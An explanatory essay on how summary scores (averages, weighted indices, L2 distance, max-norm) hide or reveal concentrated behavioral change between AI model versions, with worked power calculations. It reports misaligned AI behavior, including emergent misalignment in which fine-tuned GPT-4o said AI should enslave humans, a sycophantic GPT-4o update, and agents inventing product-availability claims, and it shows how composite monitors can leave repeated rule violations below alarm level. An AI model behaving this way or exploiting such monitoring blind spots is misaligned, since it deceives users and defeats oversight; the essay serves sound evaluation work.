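# How the choice of summary score hides or reveals concentrated change between versions of an AI model

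## How a change between two model versions is measured

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months and often alter the old ones in between. A new version usually differs from the last one in many ways. For example, it may write better code but refuse dangerous requests less reliably. Evaluators put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers, one behavior at a time. A long list of changes is hard to act on, so they usually condense it into a single number, and the new version passes if that number stays within some limit. Which versions pass depends on how evaluators condense the list.

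### Why a released model changes

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in its API, the interface through which other programs use a model, for nineteen months and ten documented releases. Besides changing the weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), providers rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), replace the filters around the model and reroute requests. Any of these changes can alter what a user sees. Eight of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish release notes, but only two flag the changes relevant to safety.

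Some changes to models are not publicly documented. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text returned. They flagged 37 sudden shifts as suspected changes. Such a shift is weak evidence of a change in behavior, since it can come from a different graphics chip or a misrouted request, which are among the causes listed in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a clear change in behavior. On a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 scored between 10 and 92, with a mean of 33, where a higher score meant more validation. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, its scores were between 70 and 75. Through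 the API, the mean stayed at about 25.

Customers also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular kind of work, such as legal research or medical triage. Developers retrain models on fresh data, sometimes including the model's own filtered output. Both kinds of training adjust the model's weights. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that this can shift behavior far from the task that prompted the training. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model flatter its users.

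An extreme side effect of this kind is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice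 and risky financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it does not simply reflect a loss of ability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" across evaluation questions, which makes it a good test case for summary scores.

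### From answers to a rate

A *dimension* is one behavior that evaluators measure separately, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting oversight. Measuring one requires a set of questions, a scorer, and a decision about which answers are acceptable. Kaplan's oversight test has 30 questions about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified by its operator, each in six wordings, for a total of 180 prompts. A second language model classifies each reply as acceptance, conditional acceptance, or refusal. Only unconditional acceptance counts as aligned, and the aligned rate is the share of replies that are aligned. Kaplan found a rate of 91.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, before any fine-tuning.

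Scoring replies involves a good deal of judgment. Domingues and colleagues have two AI judges grade each reply from 0 to 100 and count anything below 30 as misaligned, after discarding incoherent replies. They count a refusal as aligned where refusing is the right response, but exclude refusals from the calculation where they need an answer to check against a reference. Another team could make different choices and get different rates. These choices matter less when comparing versions, because mistakes that a scorer makes on both versions largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. They do not cancel if the versions differ in a way the scorer fails to detect.

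The change in a dimension is then the new rate minus the old one, in percentage points. Some evaluators rescale it. Domingues and colleagues work with rates of bad behavior and divide each rise by the room there was for it to rise:

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2 and a rise from 0% to 10% counts as 0.1, although both are rises of ten percentage points. The choice of unit therefore affects which dimension appears to have changed most, even before anyone picks a summary score.

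### The list of changes, and what a summary can hide

When models are scored on several dimensions, the result is a list of changes, one per dimension, called the *drift vector*. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a real example. It scored three successive generations of four open model lines on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Most of the benchmarks were adapted versions, and each had 200 items. Between the first and second generations of Google's Gemma, the scores changed as follows.

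| Benchmark | What it tests | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | −9.6 |
| BBQ | social bias in answering questions | −1.4 |
| ToxiGen | recognizing toxic text | +5.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | preference for stereotypes | −4.3 |
| XSTest | telling unsafe requests from safe ones | +13.6 |

The average of these five changes is a gain of 0.8 points. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the model had improved slightly, but truthfulness had dropped by almost ten points. This is an example of *masking*, in which a summary score stays within its limit although one dimension has changed by an amount that matters. Here the gains and losses cancel. This can happen easily, because Fan and colleagues found that 47.5% of all such changes between adjacent generations were declines. Masking can also happen by dilution, without any gains, when one large decline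 is averaged with many changes close to zero.

How easily a summary score hides a change depends on how the change is distributed across the dimensions of the drift vector. A *concentrated change*, which statisticians call sparse, is a large change in one or a few dimensions with little change in the rest. A *spread change*, or dense change, consists of small changes in many dimensions. Both occur in practice. Kaplan's preliminary experiment found a concentrated change, in which one dimension fell by about 18 points while the overall score stayed within the noise.

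### How much of a change is chance

If an evaluator tests the same model twice, the two scores will differ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two reasons. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question again. Data noise arises because the questions are only a sample of those the evaluator might have asked, so it remains even if the model always answers in the same way. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. A different hundred questions would typically move either score by about five, so a gap of two is too small to show that one model is better.

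The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a measured change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the arithmetic for language models. For a rate p from n independent questions with one answer each,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and for the difference between two versions, tested on separate sets of questions,

SE(difference) = √( SE(old)² + SE(new)² )

At a rate of 90%, an evaluator needs about 450 questions per version to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2 points. The evaluator needs fewer if both versions answer the same questions and their scores are compared question by question. A question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, so this comparison reduces the variation caused by difficulty. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, 225 questions are enough. Wang gives the example of a coding test with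 164 problems, where an ordinary comparison needs a gap of about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing the problems and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

The formula assumes that questions are independent. Six wordings of the same question are not, so Kaplan counts 30 questions in the oversight test rather than 180. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Evaluators often publish no error bars, though draft guidance from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, recommends them, according to Executive Gov. Researchers at NIST, CAISI's parent institute, warned in February 2026 that some ways of computing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

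Dividing a change by its standard error gives the *standardized change*. A fall of 6 points with a standard error of 2 is a standardized change of −3. With a standard error of 6, the same fall is a standardized change of −1 and could easily be due to chance. Standardizing puts noisy and precise dimensions on one scale, but a large standardized change is not necessarily important, because even a trivial behavior can show one if it is measured very precisely.

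### False alarms and power

Any rule for raising an alarm can make two kinds of error. It can raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm when the model has not changed, or it can miss a real change. Evaluators usually describe how well a rule avoids the second error by its *power*, the probability that it raises an alarm when a given change has happened. Power depends on the change in question, so a rule may have high power against a fall of 20 points in one dimension and almost none against a fall of 2.

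For a single dimension, the usual rule flags a change when the standardized change exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which produces false alarms 5% of the time. A *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model, can check this rate. Kaplan ran 40 null tests on one dimension. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference exceeded the threshold in 2 of the 40 tests, matching the expected 5%.

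The same threshold determines how large a change must be for the test to detect it reliably. A true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half the time, because chance error is as likely to push the measurement below the threshold as above it. Raising the detection rate to 80% requires a true change 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8, which is called the *minimum detectable drift*. With a standard error of 2 points, the minimum detectable drift is 5.6 points, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

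In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate test of the same type on models whose safety training they had deliberately removed by fine-tuning. For Meta's Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. The test also has a tolerance, which is the amount behavior may change before the test flags it. Some tolerance seems hard to avoid, because with enough questions an evaluator can detect a change of any size, including changes nobody minds. A regulator cannot use a standard error formula to determine how much worse a model may become at refusing harmful requests.

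### Two releases and four rules

In a simple invented example, an evaluator measures ten dimensions of a model. The measured change in each dimension has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the errors are independent. In release A, one safety dimension falls by 7 points and nothing else changes. In release B, all ten dimensions fall by 2 points.

| | True changes (points) | Standardized changes |
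|---|---|---|
| Release A | −7 in one dimension, 0 in nine | −3.5 in one, 0 in nine |
| Release B | −2 in all ten | −1 in all ten |

The standard error is realistic, because Kaplan reports a minimum detectable drift of 5.7 points for one comparison on oversight, which implies a standard error of about 2. Assuming independence is less realistic, since one scorer or one server fault can push several dimensions the same way.

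Suppose release A is worse than the old version only in refusing harmful requests. The old version refused 95% of them and release A refuses 88%, so the share it complies with rises from 5% to 12%. Release B refuses 93% but is also slightly worse at everything else. Reasonable people could disagree about which release is worse.

The evaluator sees only measured changes, which are the true changes plus chance errors. In release A, the measured changes on the nine unchanged dimensions will scatter around zero, and the largest apparent drop among them will typically be about 3 points. In release B, one or two of the ten dimensions will probably appear to have improved.

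Four rules for summarizing the changes are in common use or have serious advocates. An overall score, common in model rankings, combines all the changes into an average, a weighted index or the *L2 distance*, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The *max-norm* is the largest absolute change in any one dimension, and it suits statisticians looking for one real signal among many possible places. *Mahalanobis distance*, used in industrial quality control, rescales the changes by how much the dimensions normally vary and how they vary together. A *per-dimension limit* gives each dimension its own tolerance and counts any breach regardless of the other dimensions, just as good headlights do not make up for bad brakes in a vehicle inspection.

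Suppose the evaluator sets all four to raise false alarms equally often. Which would catch release A, and which would catch release B?

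## The case for one overall score: averages, weighted indices and L2 distance

An overall score catches release B much more often than release A. The simplest such score is the average of all the changes, and its great advantage is that it pools weak evidence. In release B each dimension falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 2 points. An evaluator who tested any one of them alone would detect the fall only 17% of the time. Averaging the ten changes leaves the fall at 2 points, because every dimension fell by that much, but it shrinks the chance error, because positive errors offset negative ones. If each of d dimensions has an independent error with standard error s, then

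SE(average) = s / √d

With ten dimensions, the standard error is 0.63 points. A 2-point fall is therefore 3.2 standard errors, and a two-sided 5% test detects it 89% of the time.

Pooling ten dimensions has the same effect as asking ten times as many questions about one. The minimum detectable drift drops from 5.6 points to 1.8 if all ten dimensions fall together. When an evaluator is looking only for falls, no test with the same false-alarm rate is better than the pooled score at detecting an equal fall across equally precise dimensions. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful test for choosing between two hypotheses.

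A single score also requires only one decision, and an average tested at the 5% level keeps a 5% false-alarm rate however many dimensions go into it. An evaluator who tests ten dimensions separately at 5% will raise at least one false alarm on an unchanged model 40% of the time, and with a hundred dimensions a false alarm is almost certain. The evaluator can correct for this, but the correction reduces the power to detect a change in each dimension.

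An average is also fairly robust to a single bad measurement. Suppose a fault in the scorer lowers the score on one dimension by 6 points. A test of that dimension alone would raise an alarm 85% of the time, while a test of the average across ten dimensions would do so 16% of the time. A team that has to investigate every alarm before shipping may value this highly.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the errors in every pair of dimensions have a correlation of only 0.2, the standard error of the average rises from 0.63 to 1.06 points. With the old cutoff, an evaluator would get false alarms 24% of the time instead of 5%. With a corrected cutoff, the evaluator would detect release B only 47% of the time. A null test on the whole set of dimensions would reveal the problem.

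### What averaging does to one large change

Suppose that one dimension changes by z standard errors and the others do not change at all. The unchanged dimensions add nothing to the total change, but they do add noise. The average change is zs/d, and dividing it by the standard error of the average gives

(zs / d) ÷ (s / √d) = z / √d

Averaging therefore divides a concentrated change, measured in standard errors, by the square root of the number of dimensions. In release A, a fall of 3.5 standard errors becomes 3.5/√10, or 1.1, and the test detects it about 20% of the time. With a hundred dimensions, the same single fall of 7 points becomes 0.35 standard errors, and the test detects it about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate.

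One dimension out of ten would have to fall by about 18 points for the average to show the fall 80% of the time. With a hundred dimensions, it would have to fall by 56 points, for example from refusing 95% of harmful requests to 39%. An evaluator who extends a test suite from ten behaviors to a hundred therefore becomes less likely to notice a problem in any one of the original ten, even though the questions about those ten haven't changed. By contrast, a fall of 2 points in all hundred dimensions would be ten standard errors of the average, and practically impossible to miss.

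Besides diluting concentrated changes, the average lets gains offset losses, because the standardized average is the sum of the signed standardized changes divided by √d. If release A had improved by 7 points in some other dimension, the true average change would be zero, and the test would flag the release no more often than it flags an unchanged model. The same training can produce both a gain and a loss. For example, a developer who trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may well make it refuse fewer harmful ones too, and an average that includes both behaviors would count the gain against the loss.

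### L2 distance and its noise floor

L2 distance avoids the cancellation by squaring each change before adding:

L2 = √( x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² )

where x₁ to x_d are the measured changes. A fall and a rise of the same size now count equally. Squaring also gives large changes more influence. A single change of 7 points contributes 49 to the sum, about as much as twelve changes of 2 points.

But chance errors no longer cancel either. Each dimension adds its squared standard error to the expected sum of squares, whether or not it has changed. With ten dimensions and a standard error of 2 points, an unchanged model has an expected sum of 40, or a distance of 6.3 points. The true distances are 7 points for release A and 6.3 for release B, so noise alone produces a distance about as large as the true changes. With a hundred dimensions, this distance rises to 20 points. A reported L2 distance is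 therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the distance an unchanged model would show.

A proper test squares the standardized changes and adds them up. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent and roughly normal, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d, the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, the sum then exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time, so 18.3 is the cutoff. A real change raises the expected sum by the total of the squared true standardized changes. That total is 3.5² = 12.25 for release A and 10 × 1² = 10 for release B.

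| True change | Average detects it | Standardized L2 detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Release A: one of 10 dimensions falls by 7 points | 20% | 65% |
| Release B: all 10 dimensions fall by 2 points | 89% | 54% |
| One of 100 dimensions falls by 7 points | 6% | 22% |

The power of the L2 test depends only on that total, not on how the change is distributed, so L2 is a reasonable compromise for an evaluator who doesn't know whether to expect a concentrated or a spread change. Release A is slightly easier to detect than release B because its total is slightly larger. Compared with the average, L2 is much more likely to detect release A but much less likely to detect release B.

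Adding dimensions also dilutes L2, but more slowly. With a hundred dimensions, noise contributes about 100 to the sum, give or take 14, and the cutoff is 124, so adding 12.25 usually leaves the sum below the cutoff. To be detected 80% of the time, a fall in a single dimension must be about 8 points when there are ten dimensions and about 13 when there are a hundred. When there are many dimensions, the required fall grows roughly with the fourth root of their number, whereas for the average it grows with the square root.

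The changes that Fan and colleagues measured between two generations of Gemma show both the strength and the weakness of squaring. The average change was a small gain, but the L2 distance is 18 points. If each score is a simple share of 200 independent items, the standard error of a change cannot exceed 5 points, and the standardized sum of squares is at least 13.2. This is above the cutoff of 11.1 for five dimensions, so the L2 test would have flagged a change that the average did not reveal. But more than half of the sum comes from an improvement of 13.6 points in telling unsafe requests from safe ones. An evaluator who saw only the distance would know that the model had changed, but not whether it had become better or worse. Setting gains to zero before squaring would fix this, although the test would then need a different cutoff.

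Standardizing the changes before computing L2, by dividing each one by its standard error, keeps the noisiest dimensions from having too much influence. Suppose that nine dimensions have a standard error of 2 points and a tenth, measured with fewer questions, has one of 6. If the evaluator adds up the raw squared changes, the nine precise dimensions together contribute 36 to the expected noise, and the tenth also contributes 36. The least reliable measurement then has as much influence on false alarms as the other nine combined.

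### How far one component can fall in two published indices

Overall scores are often weighted indices whose designers chose the alarm level by judgment. Two recent examples monitor AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks, often using other software. Both follow an agent over time instead of comparing two releases, but the arithmetic is the same.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The index has twelve components in four groups. Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and components within a group have equal weight. Each value of the index covers a window of 50 interactions, and an alarm requires values below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. If one component falls while the rest stay at 1, its weight determines how far the index drops.

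| Group | Weight | Index if one component falls to 0 | Index if the whole group falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

If every component starts at perfect stability, no single one can trigger the alarm; at least three must collapse completely. Even losing all three tool-usage components leaves the index at exactly 0.75, which is not below the alarm level. A more realistic starting point changes the result little. The systems that Rath simulated began at about 0.94. If every component starts there, the two with the largest weights can both drop to zero and the index will still be just above 0.75.

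The weights also seem inconsistent with Rath's account of the components. Rath calls the rate at which people have to override or correct the agents "the ultimate drift indicator", but this component belongs to the lowest-weighted group and makes up less than 7% of the index.

Rath uses a composite because the changes of interest are spread out. The paper describes a router (an agent that assigns work to other agents) that gradually comes to favor some agents, while database queries become less apt and handoffs less efficient. Each change is "individually minor", but together they do serious damage. The index suits this situation well because it would raise an alarm if all twelve components slipped to 0.74, even though that decline might not look dramatic in any one of them. In Rath's simulations, the four groups declined together, each by about 45% over 500 interactions. However, all 847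 workflows were simulated, so the even decline reflects how Rath modeled agents and is not evidence that real agents deteriorate this way.

The other index comes from a system of rules for agents. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, divides the rules into hard constraints, which an agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly if it then recovers. For an agent that gives financial advice, leaking personal data would violate a hard constraint and an unprofessional tone would violate a soft one. The composite drift score combines rule-breaking with a more general measure of change. With the default weights from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, it is

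D = 0.6 × (weighted share of constraints violated) + 0.4 × (shift in the agent's actions)

The shift in actions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent actions and those in a reference period. It is 0 if the agent chooses each type of action as often as before, and 1 if no type of action appears in both periods.

The financial contract in Bhardwaj's experiments had twelve constraints that could be checked at every turn of a conversation. If they are weighted equally, breaking one of them at every turn adds only 0.05 to an agent's drift score. Bhardwaj lets each deployment set its own alarm level, but says the highest score in the experiments, 0.264, was well below the level used there. By that standard, an agent could break five of the twelve constraints at every turn without raising an alarm, as long as its pattern of actions stayed the same.

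Something like this happened in the experiments with Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral. It averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn conversation, yet its mean drift score was 0.154, again well below the alarm level. Its reliability index, a broader composite that also covers recovery and performance under stress, was 0.908. The example code for AgentAssert, the software library that implements these contracts, sets the threshold for being ready to deploy at 0.90.

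Bhardwaj counts a single hard violation as a breach of contract whatever the drift score is, and operators can also see which type of constraint contributed to the drift. The score is meant to give early warning, since violations show up only after an agent has broken a rule, whereas a shift in its actions might appear beforehand. This is a sensible reason to track both violations and shifts in actions, but it is less clear why the two need to be added together, since an operator could watch them separately.

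Results on the library's own page show what the addition does. AgentAssert's developers tested three models as shopping assistants, in one session each.

| Model | Turns | Hard violations | Soft violations | Mean drift | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0.034 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.823 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.813 |

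The hard violations were invented claims that a product was available. GPT-5.3's soft violations were slow or incomplete answers. In all three sessions, the mean drift works out to 0.05 times the number of violations per turn, regardless of type, so a false claim counted the same as a slow answer. Both composites ranked the only model with no hard violations last. All three models scored below 0.90 on the reliability index, so none would have passed, and a single session is weak evidence about a model. But the ranking would mislead anyone who cared mainly about the hard constraints.

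An index also depends on what it includes. When Bhardwaj removed the soft constraints from the financial contract, GPT-5.2's reliability index rose from 0.949 to 0.975, because the index no longer included anything the model did badly on. Bhardwaj warns that "less monitoring produces better-looking numbers, not better behavior". Adding tests that a model always passes would also raise its average.

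### Unequal weights and other repairs

The most obvious repair is to give important dimensions more weight. If dimension i has weight wᵢ and standardized change zᵢ, and all the dimensions are measured equally precisely, the standardized index is

(w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d) / √( w₁² + … + w_d² )

Suppose the evaluator gives half the weight to refusing harmful requests and divides the rest equally among the other nine dimensions. Release A, in which refusals fall by 7 points, now produces a standardized change of −3.3, and the chance of detecting it rises from 20% to 91%. But if the same fall occurs in one of the other nine dimensions, the chance drops to 7%. The chance of detecting release B's change drops from 89% to 47%, because the index now depends mostly on one dimension and gains less from pooling.

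Choosing weights therefore means guessing where a change will occur. The guess may be good if the evaluator knows which behaviors a training run is likely to affect, but it will be poor for unexpected side effects such as emergent misalignment. An evaluator may also want to give a large weight to a rare but catastrophic behavior even if it almost never changes, and each such choice reduces the power to detect changes in other behaviors.

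Another fix is to replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies d scores together and takes the d-th root. If any component scores zero, the whole index is zero, however high the others are. For less extreme failures, the two averages differ little. If all ten dimensions start at 95% and one falls to 88%, the ordinary average drops by 0.70 points and the geometric mean by 0.72. The change would also make little difference to the Agent Stability Index. With Rath's weights and all other components at 1, a component in the group with the largest weight would have to fall below 0.06 to bring the geometric mean under the alarm threshold of 0.75, and one in the group with the smallest weight would have to fall to about 0.01. This is an improvement on the ordinary average, where no single component can trigger the alarm, but someone would probably notice such a large drop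 without the index.

Evaluators can also adjust how much weight the score gives to large changes, without deciding in advance which dimension matters. Statisticians have devised tests that do this by combining a sum with a maximum. A simpler option is to raise the changes to a power higher than two before adding them. A change of 7 points counts as much as twelve changes of 2 points when the changes are squared, and as much as 150 when they are raised to the fourth power. As the power increases, the smaller changes matter less, until the score depends only on the largest.

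## The case for watching the largest single change: the max-norm

For standardized changes z₁ to z_d, the max-norm is

M = max( |z₁|, |z₂|, …, |z_d| )

and the evaluator raises an alarm when M exceeds a cutoff. There is no averaging, so unchanged dimensions cannot dilute a large fall and gains elsewhere cannot offset it. The evaluator also learns which dimension set off the alarm and can retest it, whereas an L2 alarm leaves open which behavior has changed.

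The changes have to be measured in standard errors, because in raw points the cutoff depends mostly on the noisiest dimension. Suppose again that nine dimensions have a standard error of 2 points and a tenth has one of 6. On an unchanged model, chance alone moves the tenth by more than 11.8 points 5% of the time, so a cutoff in points has to be about that high. A fall of 7 points in one of the precise dimensions would then cross the cutoff less than 1% of the time. With standardized changes and a suitable cutoff, the same fall crosses it 76% of the time. Giessing and Fan (2023), in *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, recommend this rescaling for data that combine sources with different noise levels. Rescaling doesn't make the tenth dimension more precise, so that dimension would still have to fall by about 22 points before the evaluator could count on noticing.

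### The price of watching many dimensions

The largest chance fluctuation grows with the number of dimensions an evaluator watches. If the model hasn't changed and the errors are independent, the largest of ten standardized changes is typically about 1.8, the largest of a hundred about 2.7, and the largest of a thousand about 3.4. The usual cutoff of 1.96 for a single dimension is therefore too low for the largest of many.

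The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of dimensions. To keep the overall rate at 5% with ten dimensions, the evaluator tests each one at 0.5%, with a cutoff of 2.81 standard errors. With a hundred dimensions, each is tested at 0.05% and the cutoff is 3.48. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. That is true whatever the correlations between errors, so the max-norm, unlike the average, keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% even when errors are correlated.

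The cutoff rises slowly. The probability that a normal error exceeds x standard errors shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so among d dimensions the expected number of such errors is around d·e^(−x²/2). That number drops to one when

x = √(2 ln d)

which is 2.1 for ten dimensions, 3.0 for a hundred and 3.7 for a thousand. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, give a more exact version. As d grows, M² − 2 ln d + ln ln d settles into a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, provided that the correlations between dimensions are not too strong. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this leads to

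cutoff² = 2 ln d − ln ln d + 4.80

The formula is only approximate for the numbers of dimensions that evaluators usually have. With ten dimensions, it gives a cutoff of 2.93, which is stricter than necessary. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 200 to 600 dimensions, a test using the formula's cutoff produced false alarms 2.5% to 8.2% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

Resampling is an alternative that Ma, Feng and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem*, prefer because the largest change approaches its theoretical distribution slowly. They center the data, randomly flip the sign of each observation, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times to see how large it gets by chance. An evaluator who asked both versions the same questions can do much the same by randomly swapping the old and new scores on each question. If several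 dimensions are scored from the same answers, swapping all their scores together preserves the correlations between them, and the resulting cutoff can be lower than Bonferroni's.

The rising cutoff makes the max-norm less sensitive, but by less than dilution does for the other two scores. This table shows how far one dimension must fall for each score to detect the drop 80% of the time, if all the standard errors are 2 points.

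| Dimensions | Max-norm cutoff (standard errors) | Fall needed: max-norm | Fall needed: L2 | Fall needed: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.81 | 7.3 points | 8 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 3.48 | 8.6 points | 13 points | 56 points |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 9.8 points | 22 points | more than 100 points |

If an evaluator expands a test suite from ten behaviors to a thousand, a drop in any of the original behaviors must be about 2.5 points larger to be detected with the max-norm. With the average, even the largest possible drop in a single behavior would go undetected in the expanded suite.

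### Which release it catches

In release A, one dimension falls by 3.5 standard errors and crosses the cutoff of 2.81 about 76% of the time. The evaluator raises an alarm slightly more often, 77% of the time, because an unchanged dimension sometimes crosses when that one doesn't. In release B, each of the ten dimensions falls by one standard error and has a 3.5% chance of crossing, so the evaluator raises an alarm 30% of the time.

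| True change | Average | L2 | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A: one of 10 dimensions falls by 7 points | 20% | 65% | 76% |
| Release B: all 10 dimensions fall by 2 points | 89% | 54% | 30% |
| One of 100 dimensions falls by 7 points | 6% | 22% | 51% |
| All 100 dimensions fall by 2 points | almost 100% | over 99% | 48% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the max-norm. If a model became slightly worse at a hundred things, an evaluator who looked only at the largest change would miss the decline about half the time.

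Zhang (2018), in *Testing High Dimensional Mean Under Sparsity*, shows where this pattern comes from. A likelihood ratio test compares how well the data fit the best explanation involving a change with how well they fit no change. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, allowing dimension i to have changed improves the fit, measured by the log-likelihood, by zᵢ²/2. If the evaluator believes that exactly one dimension has changed but doesn't know which, the best explanation picks the dimension with the largest |zᵢ|, so the test statistic is the max-norm. If every dimension may have changed, the statistic is the sum of squares. If k dimensions have changed, it is the sum of the k largest squares. The choice between L2 and the max-norm therefore depends on how many dimensions the evaluator expects a change to affect.

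### How few dimensions, and how large a change

The theory of when each bet pays off compares tests as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose that m of d dimensions change, each by z standard errors, with independent errors. Feng and colleagues give the power of a test based on the sum of squares as approximately

power = Φ( m·z² / √(2d) − 1.645 )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The test works when the total squared change, m·z², is large compared with √(2d), which measures how much the sum fluctuates by chance. With one fall of 3.5 standard errors among a hundred dimensions, the formula gives 22%, the same as in the table.

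The max-norm instead needs at least one change that clears the largest chance fluctuation. The max-norm wins decisively when

z = c·√(ln d), with c large enough, and m is much smaller than √d / ln d

Under these conditions the power of the max-norm approaches 100%, while the power of the sum falls to its false-alarm rate. The sum wins decisively when

z shrinks toward zero, but m·z² keeps pace with √d

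Each change is then far too small to stand out, so the max-norm flags a real change no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, although the sum still detects the total.

Some of the max-norm's loss of sensitivity is unavoidable. An evaluator who doesn't know where to look must set a cutoff high enough to account for all the places where chance might produce a large number. Feng and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Cai, Liu and Xia that if c is too small, no test with a controlled false-alarm rate can reliably detect a change in so few dimensions.

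These results apply to very large numbers of dimensions and leave the constants open, so they can't be used to tell which score is better for ten or a hundred dimensions. We can calculate that directly by splitting the total squared change in release A, 12.25, equally among several dimensions, which leaves the power of L2 unchanged. With ten dimensions, the max-norm is already behind when two dimensions share the change, raising an alarm 62% of the time compared with 65% for L2. With a hundred dimensions, it is still ahead when three dimensions share the change, but falls slightly behind when four do. By this standard, a change is "concentrated" if it affects one behavior in ten, or up to about three in a hundred.

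Both scores belong to the family of Lp norms, which raise each absolute change to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root:

Lp = ( |x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p )^(1/p)

L2 is the case p = 2, and the max-norm is the limit as p grows without bound. The ordinary average is not in the family, because it keeps the signs of the changes. The true changes in the two example releases have these norms, in points:

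| Exponent p | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.6 |
| ∞ (max-norm) | 7 | 2 |

As the exponent grows, release A's norm stays the same, while release B's falls from nearly three times A's to less than a third of it. In *Bootstrapping ℓ_p-Statistics in High Dimensions*, Giessing and Fan (2020) recommend small exponents for finding groups that matter together, such as sets of genes, and large ones for finding single anomalies, as in medical imaging.

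Giessing and Fan's 2023 paper places the dividing line at p = ln d. Tests with exponents below it can detect spread changes that tests with larger exponents miss, and tests with exponents above it can detect concentrated changes that tests with smaller exponents miss. They also compare how quickly each test accumulates evidence as the sample grows. For independent dimensions, their lower bounds are best at p = 2 for spread changes and at p = ln d for concentrated ones, so the max-norm is not best in either case, which they call surprising. This result matters little in practice for a short list of behaviors, since ln d is only 2.3 for ten dimensions and 4.6 for a hundred. But it does suggest that an evaluator loses nothing by using a moderately high exponent instead of the maximum.

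### Catching spread change as well

The max-norm can understate a change that is spread over many behaviors, as in release B, and some changes of this kind may be harmful. Evaluators rarely know in advance whether to expect a concentrated change or a spread-out one, but they can use more than one score.

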